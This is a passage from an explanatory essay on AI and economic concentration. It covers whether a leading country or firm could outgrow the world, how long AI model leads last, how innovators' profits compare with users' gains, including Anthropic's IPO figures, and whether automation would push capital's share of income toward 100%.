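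Critics of the diffusion argument reply that copying happens at human speed. Suppose a follower's engineers need two years to copy a new product. When output doubles every 30 years, a two-year delay leaves the leader only 5% ahead. If the leader's economy grew 100 times as fast and copying still took two years, the leader would be about 100 times ahead. Whatever the follower learned would be obsolete before its factories could use it. Leaks might also become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know any secrets.

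But the followers would probably have AI too. If their machines sped up copying as much as the leader's machines sped up invention, the delay would shrink from two years to about a week, and the leader would again be only 5% ahead. Copying should be easier than invention, since it starts from a working example. The gap then depends on how good the followers' AI is during the fastest period of growth. A follower should be able to keep up if it can buy nearly the best AI, from one of several competing sellers or from a second country, but it will fall far behind if its own systems are much weaker and the leader refuses to sell.

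### The danger of setting a precedent

If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, then by Davidson's argument 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the original bloc might foresee this and prefer a world in which no group outgrows the rest.

Davidson gives several reasons why that fear might not stop a bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or AI might help them make binding promises to stay together. He finds two other reasons more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the members against outsiders without giving them a basis for splitting later. And if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent half of its own economy from breaking away. The last reason is strong but applies only to a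 country that has a majority by itself. An alliance with 50.5% of world output has no common government, and its weaker members would have to trust promises that the stronger ones could later break.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep the technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries can't keep up. The United States has already formed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. A bloc whose members sell chips and AI freely to one another could concentrate output in a large group of countries, but no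 single member would have nearly all of it.

### Unclaimed resources in space

A head start in growth loses its value once the leader reaches the limits of technology and the followers catch up. It could become permanent if the leader had meanwhile taken resources that cannot be copied, such as the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that captured all of it might increase its output about a billionfold if it had enough materials. Davidson argues that a country that controlled the solar system would have more than 99.9% of all accessible resources.

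Davidson distinguishes between making a lead permanent and creating one. If each country claims resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system. Its share does not rise, but it no longer falls when others catch up in technology. To go from 60% of output to more than 90% of the resources, the country would need an advantage from arriving first, such as the ability to occupy the best sites and keep latecomers away. He leaves open whether space offers such an advantage.

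Other countries would have good reason to resist if they foresaw this, since a loss in space could be irreversible. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it has no rule for dividing the sun's energy. Davidson suggests that the leader might promise to respect other countries' sovereignty on Earth, but such a promise would be subject to the commitment problem that Fearon described.

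### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or even sabotaging its rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour, but it would still need machines and factories.

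Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. A company couldn't buy half of that, so it would have to build its own capital, using machines that make more machines. He supposes, generously, that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would need to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. If it doubled only once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

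Davidson later revised this calculation in the company's favour. He now thinks the relevant moment comes after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. By then the company's AI would be well beyond AGI and might design machines that multiply much faster. He still thinks it unlikely, though plausible, that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company has one advantage over a country, since it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals without having to restrain competing firms. But it would depend on suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large part of the gains or wait a few months and deal with a competitor.

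Governments are the larger obstacle, since a firm building more industrial capacity than its own country would be an obvious threat to them. From the 1750s, the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, conquered and then ruled much of India. But Parliament tightened its control over the company in stages, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

### What happened after the Industrial Revolution

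Davidson uses Britain's eightfold rise to estimate what an AI leader might gain, but his figures begin in 1500, more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put Britain at roughly 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. If American output rose by the same factor relative to everyone else's, the US share would grow from 25% to about half. That is on the edge of the majority Davidson's argument requires and well short of 72%.

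Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading. Parliament banned artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton business in an English mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped build spinning machines there from memory. Britain never produced close to half of the world's output, and the countries that copied it caught up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook Britain by spreading new machine tools and production methods widely through its economy. On his account, being first to invent something matters less than how many firms and workers learn to use it. That favours any follower with good engineers and open access to the technology.

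Diffusion worked much less well outside this small group of industrial countries. Historians call the result the Great Divergence. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites the economist Lant Pritchett, who documented how incomes diverged as modern growth began. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri help to explain why in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that over two centuries, poor countries came to adopt new technologies with less of a lag behind rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used those technologies grew. A country may have tractors, for instance, but use them on only a few of its farms. For AI, this suggests that access to a good model will not be enough for a poor country to keep up with the leader.

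Stronger states also took by force what they could not have won through growth alone. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 with a fleet that included steamships. By the early twentieth century Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people, although its own economy produced less than a tenth of the world's output. Davidson's threshold of one half is therefore too high for a leader willing to conquer. However, several of the countries that might fall behind today have nuclear weapons, which China lacked.

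Since the Second World War, several poorer countries have largely caught up with the richest. By 2022, inflation-adjusted output per person was about $47,000 in Japan and South Korea and $52,000 in the United States, according to data Forethought reproduces. China had reached $19,000 and India $7,000. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. Much of this catching up relied on cheap labour, an advantage that robots could remove.

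Leads have lasted for generations in some parts of the world and eroded within decades in others, but none has brought one country a majority of world output. The leading economies grew by only a few per cent a year during this time. Even powerful technologies can take decades to change an economy, as Karger and colleagues note. Followers could catch up despite such delays at 2% growth, but not if output doubled every two years. Followers have copied leaders before, but they have never had to do so that quickly.

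### How long leads in AI last now

Leads among AI models are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place in turn, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

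Companies hold the lead for longer than their models do. In December 2024, o1 replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI held first place for more than six months without a break. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, so leads would be somewhat longer if it ignored differences within the margin of error.

Another measure is the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the closed one was not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do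 not always release their best systems. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

The American lead has been more durable than any company's. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Competition among American firms can change the leading model every few weeks without changing the leading country. The gap between countries is what matters for Davidson's argument.

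These figures come from a time when people still directed most AI research, and ideas spread as researchers changed employers, read one another's papers and learned from rivals' products. If AI systems took over the work, a company with a better model would also have better researchers, and its lead might help it pull further ahead. In early 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was eight points on Epoch AI's index. If progress became ten times as fast and open models stayed the same number of months behind, the gap would be 80 points, more than three times the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A company might also keep its best system for internal research. The index would not show that lead, the most important one, because it covers only models with enough public test results.

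Automated research might equally run into limits that more intelligence cannot remove quickly. Experiments need chips, and several companies and countries own large numbers of them. Once the easy software improvements ran out, followers could reach the leader's level a few months later. The leader would have to build factories or robots, or gain control of the chip supply, before its rivals caught up.

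## Do the profits of a new technology go to its makers or its users?

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. If transformative technologies follow the same pattern, a company could invent one, lead the market for years and still keep only a small part of the gains.

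### How Nordhaus reached 2%

Nordhaus measured what he called Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These are the profits a firm earns from an innovation on top of a normal return on its investment. Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $100 product for $90. Until rivals copy the method, the firm can hold the price near $100 and keep most of the $10 saving. Once they do, competition pushes the price towards $90, and buyers get the saving instead.

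If innovators kept much of the value they created, profits across the economy should be noticeably higher when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus looked for this effect in data on American nonfarm business and found that it was small. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the value of an innovation at first. He judged that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up, while the saving from the innovation continues indefinitely.

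A simplified formula comes close to his result. If an innovator starts with a fraction *a* of the yearly value, that fraction shrinks at a rate *d*, and future benefits count for less at a discount rate *r*, the innovator's share of the total value is

a × r ÷ (r + d).

With a = 7%, d = 20% and r = 9%, the share is 2.2%, which is Nordhaus's figure.

An average like this hides large differences between innovations. If 100 innovations were equally valuable, and the makers of 99 each kept 1% of their innovation's value while the maker of the other kept all of it, the average would be about 2%. Much productivity growth also comes from ideas that nobody can own, such as published science or a better way to organise a warehouse, and these pull the average down. The maker of a patented drug or a dominant operating system may keep far more. Nordhaus's data also end in 2001, before Google became a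 very large company and before Facebook existed.

Even a small share of the gains can be a very large sum. If AI doubled a world output of $100 trillion a year, 2% of the increase would be $2 trillion a year, and a single company might receive most of it. Users would gain the other 98%, so this outcome could meet the definition of shared gains while making a few shareholders richer than anyone has ever been.

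### One supplier, then two

Suppose a company sells an AI system that does a certain kind of task. It spends $1 billion a year developing the system, regardless of how much customers use it, and $10 on computing for each task. Customers would buy 100 million tasks a year at a price of $10 per task, and one million fewer for each dollar added to the price.

With no competitor, the company earns the most by charging $60 a task. It sells 50 million tasks and makes $1.5 billion after all costs. Users also gain, because many of them would have paid more than $60. The difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, called the users' surplus, is $1.25 billion.

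An equal rival then enters the market, having also spent $1 billion on development. If one supplier charges $60, the other can take all its customers by charging $59, and the two undercut each other until the price reaches $10. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The users' surplus rises to $5 billion, and each supplier loses everything it spent on development.

| | Price per task | Tasks sold | Users' surplus | Profit after development costs |
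|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $60 | 50 million | $1.25 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Two equal suppliers in a price war | $10 | 100 million | $5 billion | Loss of $1 billion each |
| Two equal suppliers with limited capacity | $43 | 67 million | $2.2 billion | $0.1 billion each |
| One supplier and a weaker free model | $25 | 85 million | $3.6 billion | $0.3 billion |

A price war can't last forever, because a supplier that never recovers its development costs will leave, so the table includes two milder cases. In the first, both suppliers must book computing capacity in advance, so neither can serve all the other's customers and both can make a small profit. In the second, the rival is a free model that anyone can run for $10 a task, but users consider the leader's work worth $15 more, so the leader can charge up to $25. A follower can therefore hold down the price without catching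 up, and the closer it gets, the less the leader can charge.

### Which forces are stronger in AI

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found that large AI models are very expensive to train, much cheaper to adapt to a particular use, and cheaper still to run. One model can also serve many industries, so a company can spread the cost of training over a huge number of customers.

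Competition among AI developers was nonetheless fierce. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's company xAI produced one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. Meta gave its Llama models away, partly because it made its money from advertising and partly because its models were not good enough to sell against the best.

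Rising fixed costs have the opposite effect. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled every year. In the example above, two suppliers with limited capacity can both survive if development costs $1 billion a year. If it costs $1.2 billion, both lose money, and only one can stay in the market. If the number of customers also doubled, both could survive again. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or expected sales would grow faster.

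Network effects, which helped a few companies to dominate social media, are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a user of ChatGPT gains little when someone else signs up. Data could give a large supplier a bigger advantage. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI systems improve through use, which strengthens the firms that already have good ones. Korinek and Vipra accept that user data helps but do not think it is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can benefit more from new data than the leader does if each addition is worth much less than the one before. Habit probably protects a leading company more than either effect, since many users never try an alternative.

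Control of scarce inputs is the clearest source of high profits. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres, the chips that most AI models run on. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia made an operating profit of about $81 billion on revenue of about $130 billion, a margin of 62%. AI developers all needed its chips, so competition among them increased demand.

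The number of competing models is therefore a poor measure of competition. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several rival models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips, which should weaken Nvidia's position. But a company that owns chips, cloud services and models can refuse to supply its rivals or charge them more.

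### Falling prices and the cost of a finished task

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% within 20 months of GPT-4's release, while its answers improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had been falling by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900 depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) puts the decline at a factor of five to ten a year.

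Critics answer that customers want finished work, which now takes many more tokens. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and AI agents may work on one job for hours. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a new model uses 20 times as many tokens on a task, the task costs twice as much. Korinek and Vipra had already identified the practical question as how much AI output it takes to replace an hour of a person's work and what that output costs.

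The two sides are largely talking about the prices of different things. Tasks that AI could already do two years ago are now much cheaper. The hardest tasks it can do today may be expensive, but nobody could buy them before at any price. An extra option usually doesn't make buyers worse off if the old one remains on sale. But a supplier may withdraw its older models, and a law firm may have to pay for the best system because its opponents have done so.

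Lower prices for AI also benefit businesses before they benefit households. If a bank halves its costs but faces little competition, its customers may notice no difference. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research which found that American firms investing more heavily in AI grew faster, but that the gains went mainly to larger firms and came with greater concentration in their industries. Consumers therefore need competition among the businesses that use AI as well as among its suppliers.

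### What the companies' accounts show

Reports of an AI boom often give companies' revenue but not their profit, which is what remains after costs. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Annualised figures usually multiply a recent month's sales by 12. OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that the filing was confidential, which keeps the company's accounts out of public view.

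Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. US rules require a company of its size to have the annual accounts in such a filing audited, but not the part-year figures, so an auditor should have checked the numbers for 2023 to 2025 but not necessarily those for 2026. Anthropic notes on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the main figures.

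| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.04 billion | $0.39 billion | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.55 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Net loss | $1.53 billion | $8.31 billion | $41.97 billion | $80.75 billion |

The net loss is a poor guide to the business because $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion took no cash out of the company. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

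The operating result, which compares sales with the cost of running the business, is more informative. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). It earned about eight cents per dollar of revenue, compared with Nvidia's 62 cents in the earlier period. This was the first profitable quarter of the six in the filing. Anthropic's operating losses from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026 totaled about $12 billion.

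Much of Anthropic's revenue went to other companies. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs equalled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. It also cites a New York Times count that put Anthropic's agreements for chips, data centres and other computing capacity at up to $807 billion over ten years, though some of them are conditional. One of the suppliers, Google, also sells competing models.

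None of these figures measures what users gained. A group of customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, which is an indirect sign that they benefited. Most of them could have bought a similar model elsewhere, so they presumably thought the work was worth more than it cost. Large buyers may also be able to bargain, since five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

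Market positions have changed quickly as well. Korinek and Vipra reproduce an estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, with Anthropic grouped under "others". By October 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The market therefore has no permanent winner yet, although both companies are far larger than any that might start today.

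### What investors expect

Investors are paying for profits that do not yet exist. The Irish Times reported that Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. At 25 times yearly earnings, a fairly common ratio for a growing company, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires a profit of $60 billion a year. If that were 2% of the value Anthropic created, the company would be creating $3 trillion of value a year, or about 3% of world output. A profit of this size would therefore fit Nordhaus's average if AI turned out to be very valuable. If AI added much less to the economy, Anthropic could earn $60 billion only by keeping a larger share of the benefits than innovators usually have.

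*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips would pay off quickly. Marciniak compares the boom with the telecommunications bubble of the late 1990s. Investment by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but the industry's cables stayed in the ground and later carried internet traffic, so shareholders had in effect subsidised users.

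A similar crash in AI would leave less behind. Buildings and power connections last, but AI chips lose their value within a few years as better ones arrive. Marciniak also notes that profitable technology companies are paying for much of the present investment, whereas indebted newcomers built many of the telecommunications networks. The technology companies can survive a bad investment and buy assets that weaker competitors are forced to sell, so even if a crash benefited users at first, it might leave fewer suppliers competing for them later.

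### Would the 2% survive a large lead?

Nordhaus's estimate is for an economy in which innovators usually had competitors and lost their advantage within a few years. The formula above shows how much the estimate depends on these two conditions. The table keeps the discount rate at 9% and varies the other inputs.

| Share of the value kept at first | How fast that share shrinks | Share of the total value kept |
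|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year | 2.2% |
| 50% | By half every three months | 1.6% |
| 50% | 20% a year | 16% |
| 50% | 5% a year | 32% |
| 50% | Never | 50% |

A company that took half the value of each new model, but whose share then halved every three months, would end up with a smaller share of the total value than Nordhaus's average innovator. The short leads of recent AI models therefore benefit users. If the same company could hold off its rivals for decades, its share would be many times the historical average.

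Korinek and Vipra think an AI company could gain a lead over its rivals if its best internal model speeds up its work on the next one, as long as further progress does not become harder too fast. They add that if AI could eventually do any work a person can do, the market for AI models would be the whole economy, and a monopoly in it would bring political power as well as profit.

A leader might also keep its best system for its own use instead of selling access. This would affect prices less than one might expect. Suppose law firms charge $60 for a task that only one company's AI can do for $10. The company could open its own law firm, charge $59 and keep $49. Or it could sell access to existing firms at $59 a task and also keep $49. Clients save almost nothing either way, because the company has no competitor. If a rival sold access to an equally good system, the price would fall towards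 $10.

Keeping the system private is more useful for protecting the lead. Rivals can't learn from a product that is not on sale, and the company can devote more of its scarce chips to research. In the formula, secrecy makes the innovator's share shrink more slowly. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could counter this by making leading companies share research results and give outsiders rapid access to their most capable tools, though they accept that this might create safety risks.

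AI companies already both sell their systems and use them privately. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic cannot easily stop selling in the meantime. Its computing agreements would cost an average of about $80 billion a year if they all went ahead in full. The revenue figure it gave investors for the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion, amounts to about $67 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs customers, unless its private use of AI brings in as much money. Google would find it easier to keep its best system to itself, because it can pay for data centres out of its advertising profits.

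## What happens to wages and wealth if machines can replace labour?

Competition among AI companies can pass the benefits of AI on to users through lower prices, but people also need an income to buy things. Most people earn theirs by working. The part of national income that isn't paid for labour goes to owners of capital, which means everything productive besides labour, such as machines, buildings and software. Their share of national income, called the capital share, has usually been between 20% and 40% in rich countries, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

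In a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would raise the capital share towards 100%. Unless governments redistributed on a huge scale, they say, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs.

### Why more capital has usually raised wages

A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third. If hammers become plentiful and carpenters do not, each hammer earns its owner less and each hour of carpentry is worth more. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price of water eventually falls so far that together they earn less than before, and the people who drink the water gain.

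How far this effect goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker. Economists often describe production with a formula in which this elasticity, σ, is constant:

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

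Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, the capital share s follows from

s ÷ (1 − s) = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is below 1, economists call capital and labour gross complements. The exponent is negative, so more capital per worker lowers the capital share. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and more capital per worker raises the capital share.

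Suppose the capital share starts at 35%, so s ÷ (1 − s) is 0.54, and capital per worker rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.054, and the capital share falls to about 5%. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.70, and the capital share rises to about 63%. The same formula gives the change in wages and in the owners' total income.

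| Elasticity | Capital share after the rise | Output per worker | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 63% | 3.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Infinite | 84% | 4.2 times | unchanged | 10 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times the capital but a fifth of the income, as in the example of the well-diggers in the desert. Wages rise in every case except the last, where machines are perfect substitutes for people and wages stay the same. In this formula, accumulating capital never lowers wages, but an invention that lets machines do what only people could do before can lower them because it changes the formula.

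### The elasticity so far

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. This makes incomes ever more unequal only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. If it is below 1, accumulating more capital reduces the share of income that goes to its owners.

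Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Among countries with the most advanced technology, a smaller share of income tends to go to capital in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour. But if an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, and inventors would concentrate on the robots.

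Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. If the elasticity were below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the anomaly may disappear if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for depreciation.

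They have the stronger case. But all these estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, so a low elasticity in the past is weak evidence about machines that don't. The capital share in American business outside farming recently reached 44%, above its usual range, though the share for the whole economy is lower and has risen less.

### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could in principle make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human labour. People might still work, but a shortage of workers would never hold up production. Robots would stay useful as their numbers grew, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. The distribution of income would then depend on who owned the capital.

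The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same rate of return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

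However, some kinds of wealth would be more productive than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Company shares are a better claim on an automated economy, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. In 2023 the richest 1% of households held 54% of the publicly traded shares that households owned, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half held 1%. Even if shares were split equally within each group, their Gini coefficient would be 0.90, and Trammell and Patel infer that the true figure is well above that.

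Unequal saving could then widen the gap without limit. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half of each year's return. After 50 years the first is about 78 times as rich as the second. At a return of 5%, the first would be only about three times as rich, so differences in saving matter far more when wealth grows quickly. But at 20%, even the person who spends half ends up with 117 times the original fortune. The example therefore fits the definition of shared gains for people who start with some capital, but those who start with none receive none of these returns.

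Rich investors also earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments did better than smaller ones, probably because they could afford better managers and had more investments to choose from. Some of the fastest growth happens in young companies that are not publicly traded. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to value the technology, while a small saver would have to guess.

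Anthropic and OpenAI have since made plans to list their shares. If they do, ordinary savers will be able to buy them, but founders, staff and private investors will already have received the gains from the companies' earlier growth.

Founders often start with much less money than their investors, and the new fortunes they build have limited the advantage of old ones. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems can found and run companies, because the owners of those systems would collect the founders' rewards. Young people also build savings from their wages today, but if wages were tiny compared with income from capital, a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

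### Poor countries and the end of catching up

Poorer countries have been catching up since the Second World War largely by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. A machine that needs no workers doesn't give these countries that advantage. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they start with.

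Investors might still build automated factories in poor countries, because they would no longer have to look for skilled staff. Output would then spread around the world, but the income would go to the owners abroad. A few countries have natural resources that an automated economy needs, which is partly why American companies are building data centres in the Gulf. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income might stay near 5% for a long time. Foreigners also own much of the resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's.

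Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, had already warned that AI could reverse developing countries' gains of the past half century. They add that the new technologies tend to save resources as well as labour, which would hurt countries that export raw materials. They also argue that winner-take-most markets favour the countries where the leading firms are based.

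Neither argument implies that poor countries must become poorer in absolute terms. But a country whose people own little capital would lose the one method that has reliably narrowed the gap with rich countries.

### Would labour's share fall all the way to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but objects that a rise to 60% or 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. He argues that the share can reach 100% only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital accumulates without limit. Unlimited accumulation requires both an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 and a return on capital that stays above what savers demand plus depreciation, however much capital already exists.

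In the earlier example, suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, so that a 35% capital share means a return of 11.7% a year. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 4.1%. If 5% of capital wears out every year and savers want a 3% return after replacing it, they stop adding capital when the return falls to 8%. At that point, capital per worker is a little under four times its original level and the capital share is 51%.

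AI could also raise the hurdle, because the rapid progress that makes machines good at replacing people also makes older machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, in which case the return would have to stay above 33% for ever.

The strength of this objection depends on how fast machines could build more machines. If a robot factory could build a copy of itself every year, roughly the doubling time Davidson expected just after AGI, its return would be around 100%, far above Albrecht's hurdle. Such returns could not last for ever, because land, energy or materials would run short, but the income would then go to the owners of the land and materials. Trammell and Patel themselves expect the share of income going to natural resources to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Albrecht gives good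 reasons to expect labour to keep earning a substantial share for a long period, but weaker reasons to expect that share to last.

### Demand for human work

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts that labour would lose its value at all. In *AI and the Human Condition*, his Stratechery reply to the essay, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% did two centuries later. Machines replaced them, food became far cheaper, and people moved into much better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. His own trade, podcasting, did not exist thirty years ago.

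Former farm workers could move into factories and offices because machines could not do everything there. Full automation would by definition remove that option. Thompson therefore relies mainly on another claim, that people want other people. He thinks they would rather have a human lover than a robot, and he expects them to value art more when they know a person made it. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of appealing to human nature selectively. He argues that if people will still envy those who own more in a world of plenty, they will also still want one another's company and attention, and will pay for it.

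Demand for work that people insist on having done by humans could raise total pay a great deal, even if that work made up a small part of the economy. Suppose output rises a hundredfold and people spend only 10% of it on such work. If labour originally received 65% of income, total pay would be about 15 times as high as before. Spending might also shift towards human work as everything else became cheap.

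Trammell and Patel reply in a note that full automation requires only that buyers see the machine's version as a reasonable substitute, not that machines take every job. Buyers would then not move their spending to human work as machine-made goods become plentiful. The disagreement is therefore about future tastes, which nobody can measure yet. Podcasting may also be a poor example for Thompson, because one popular host can serve millions of listeners and leave little demand for the rest. Nursing, teaching and live music would support many more people.

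Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they wanted. Ownership would not matter then for food or clothing. But a person with no capital and no work they could sell would get none of this abundance unless somebody provided it.

### Would property rights survive?

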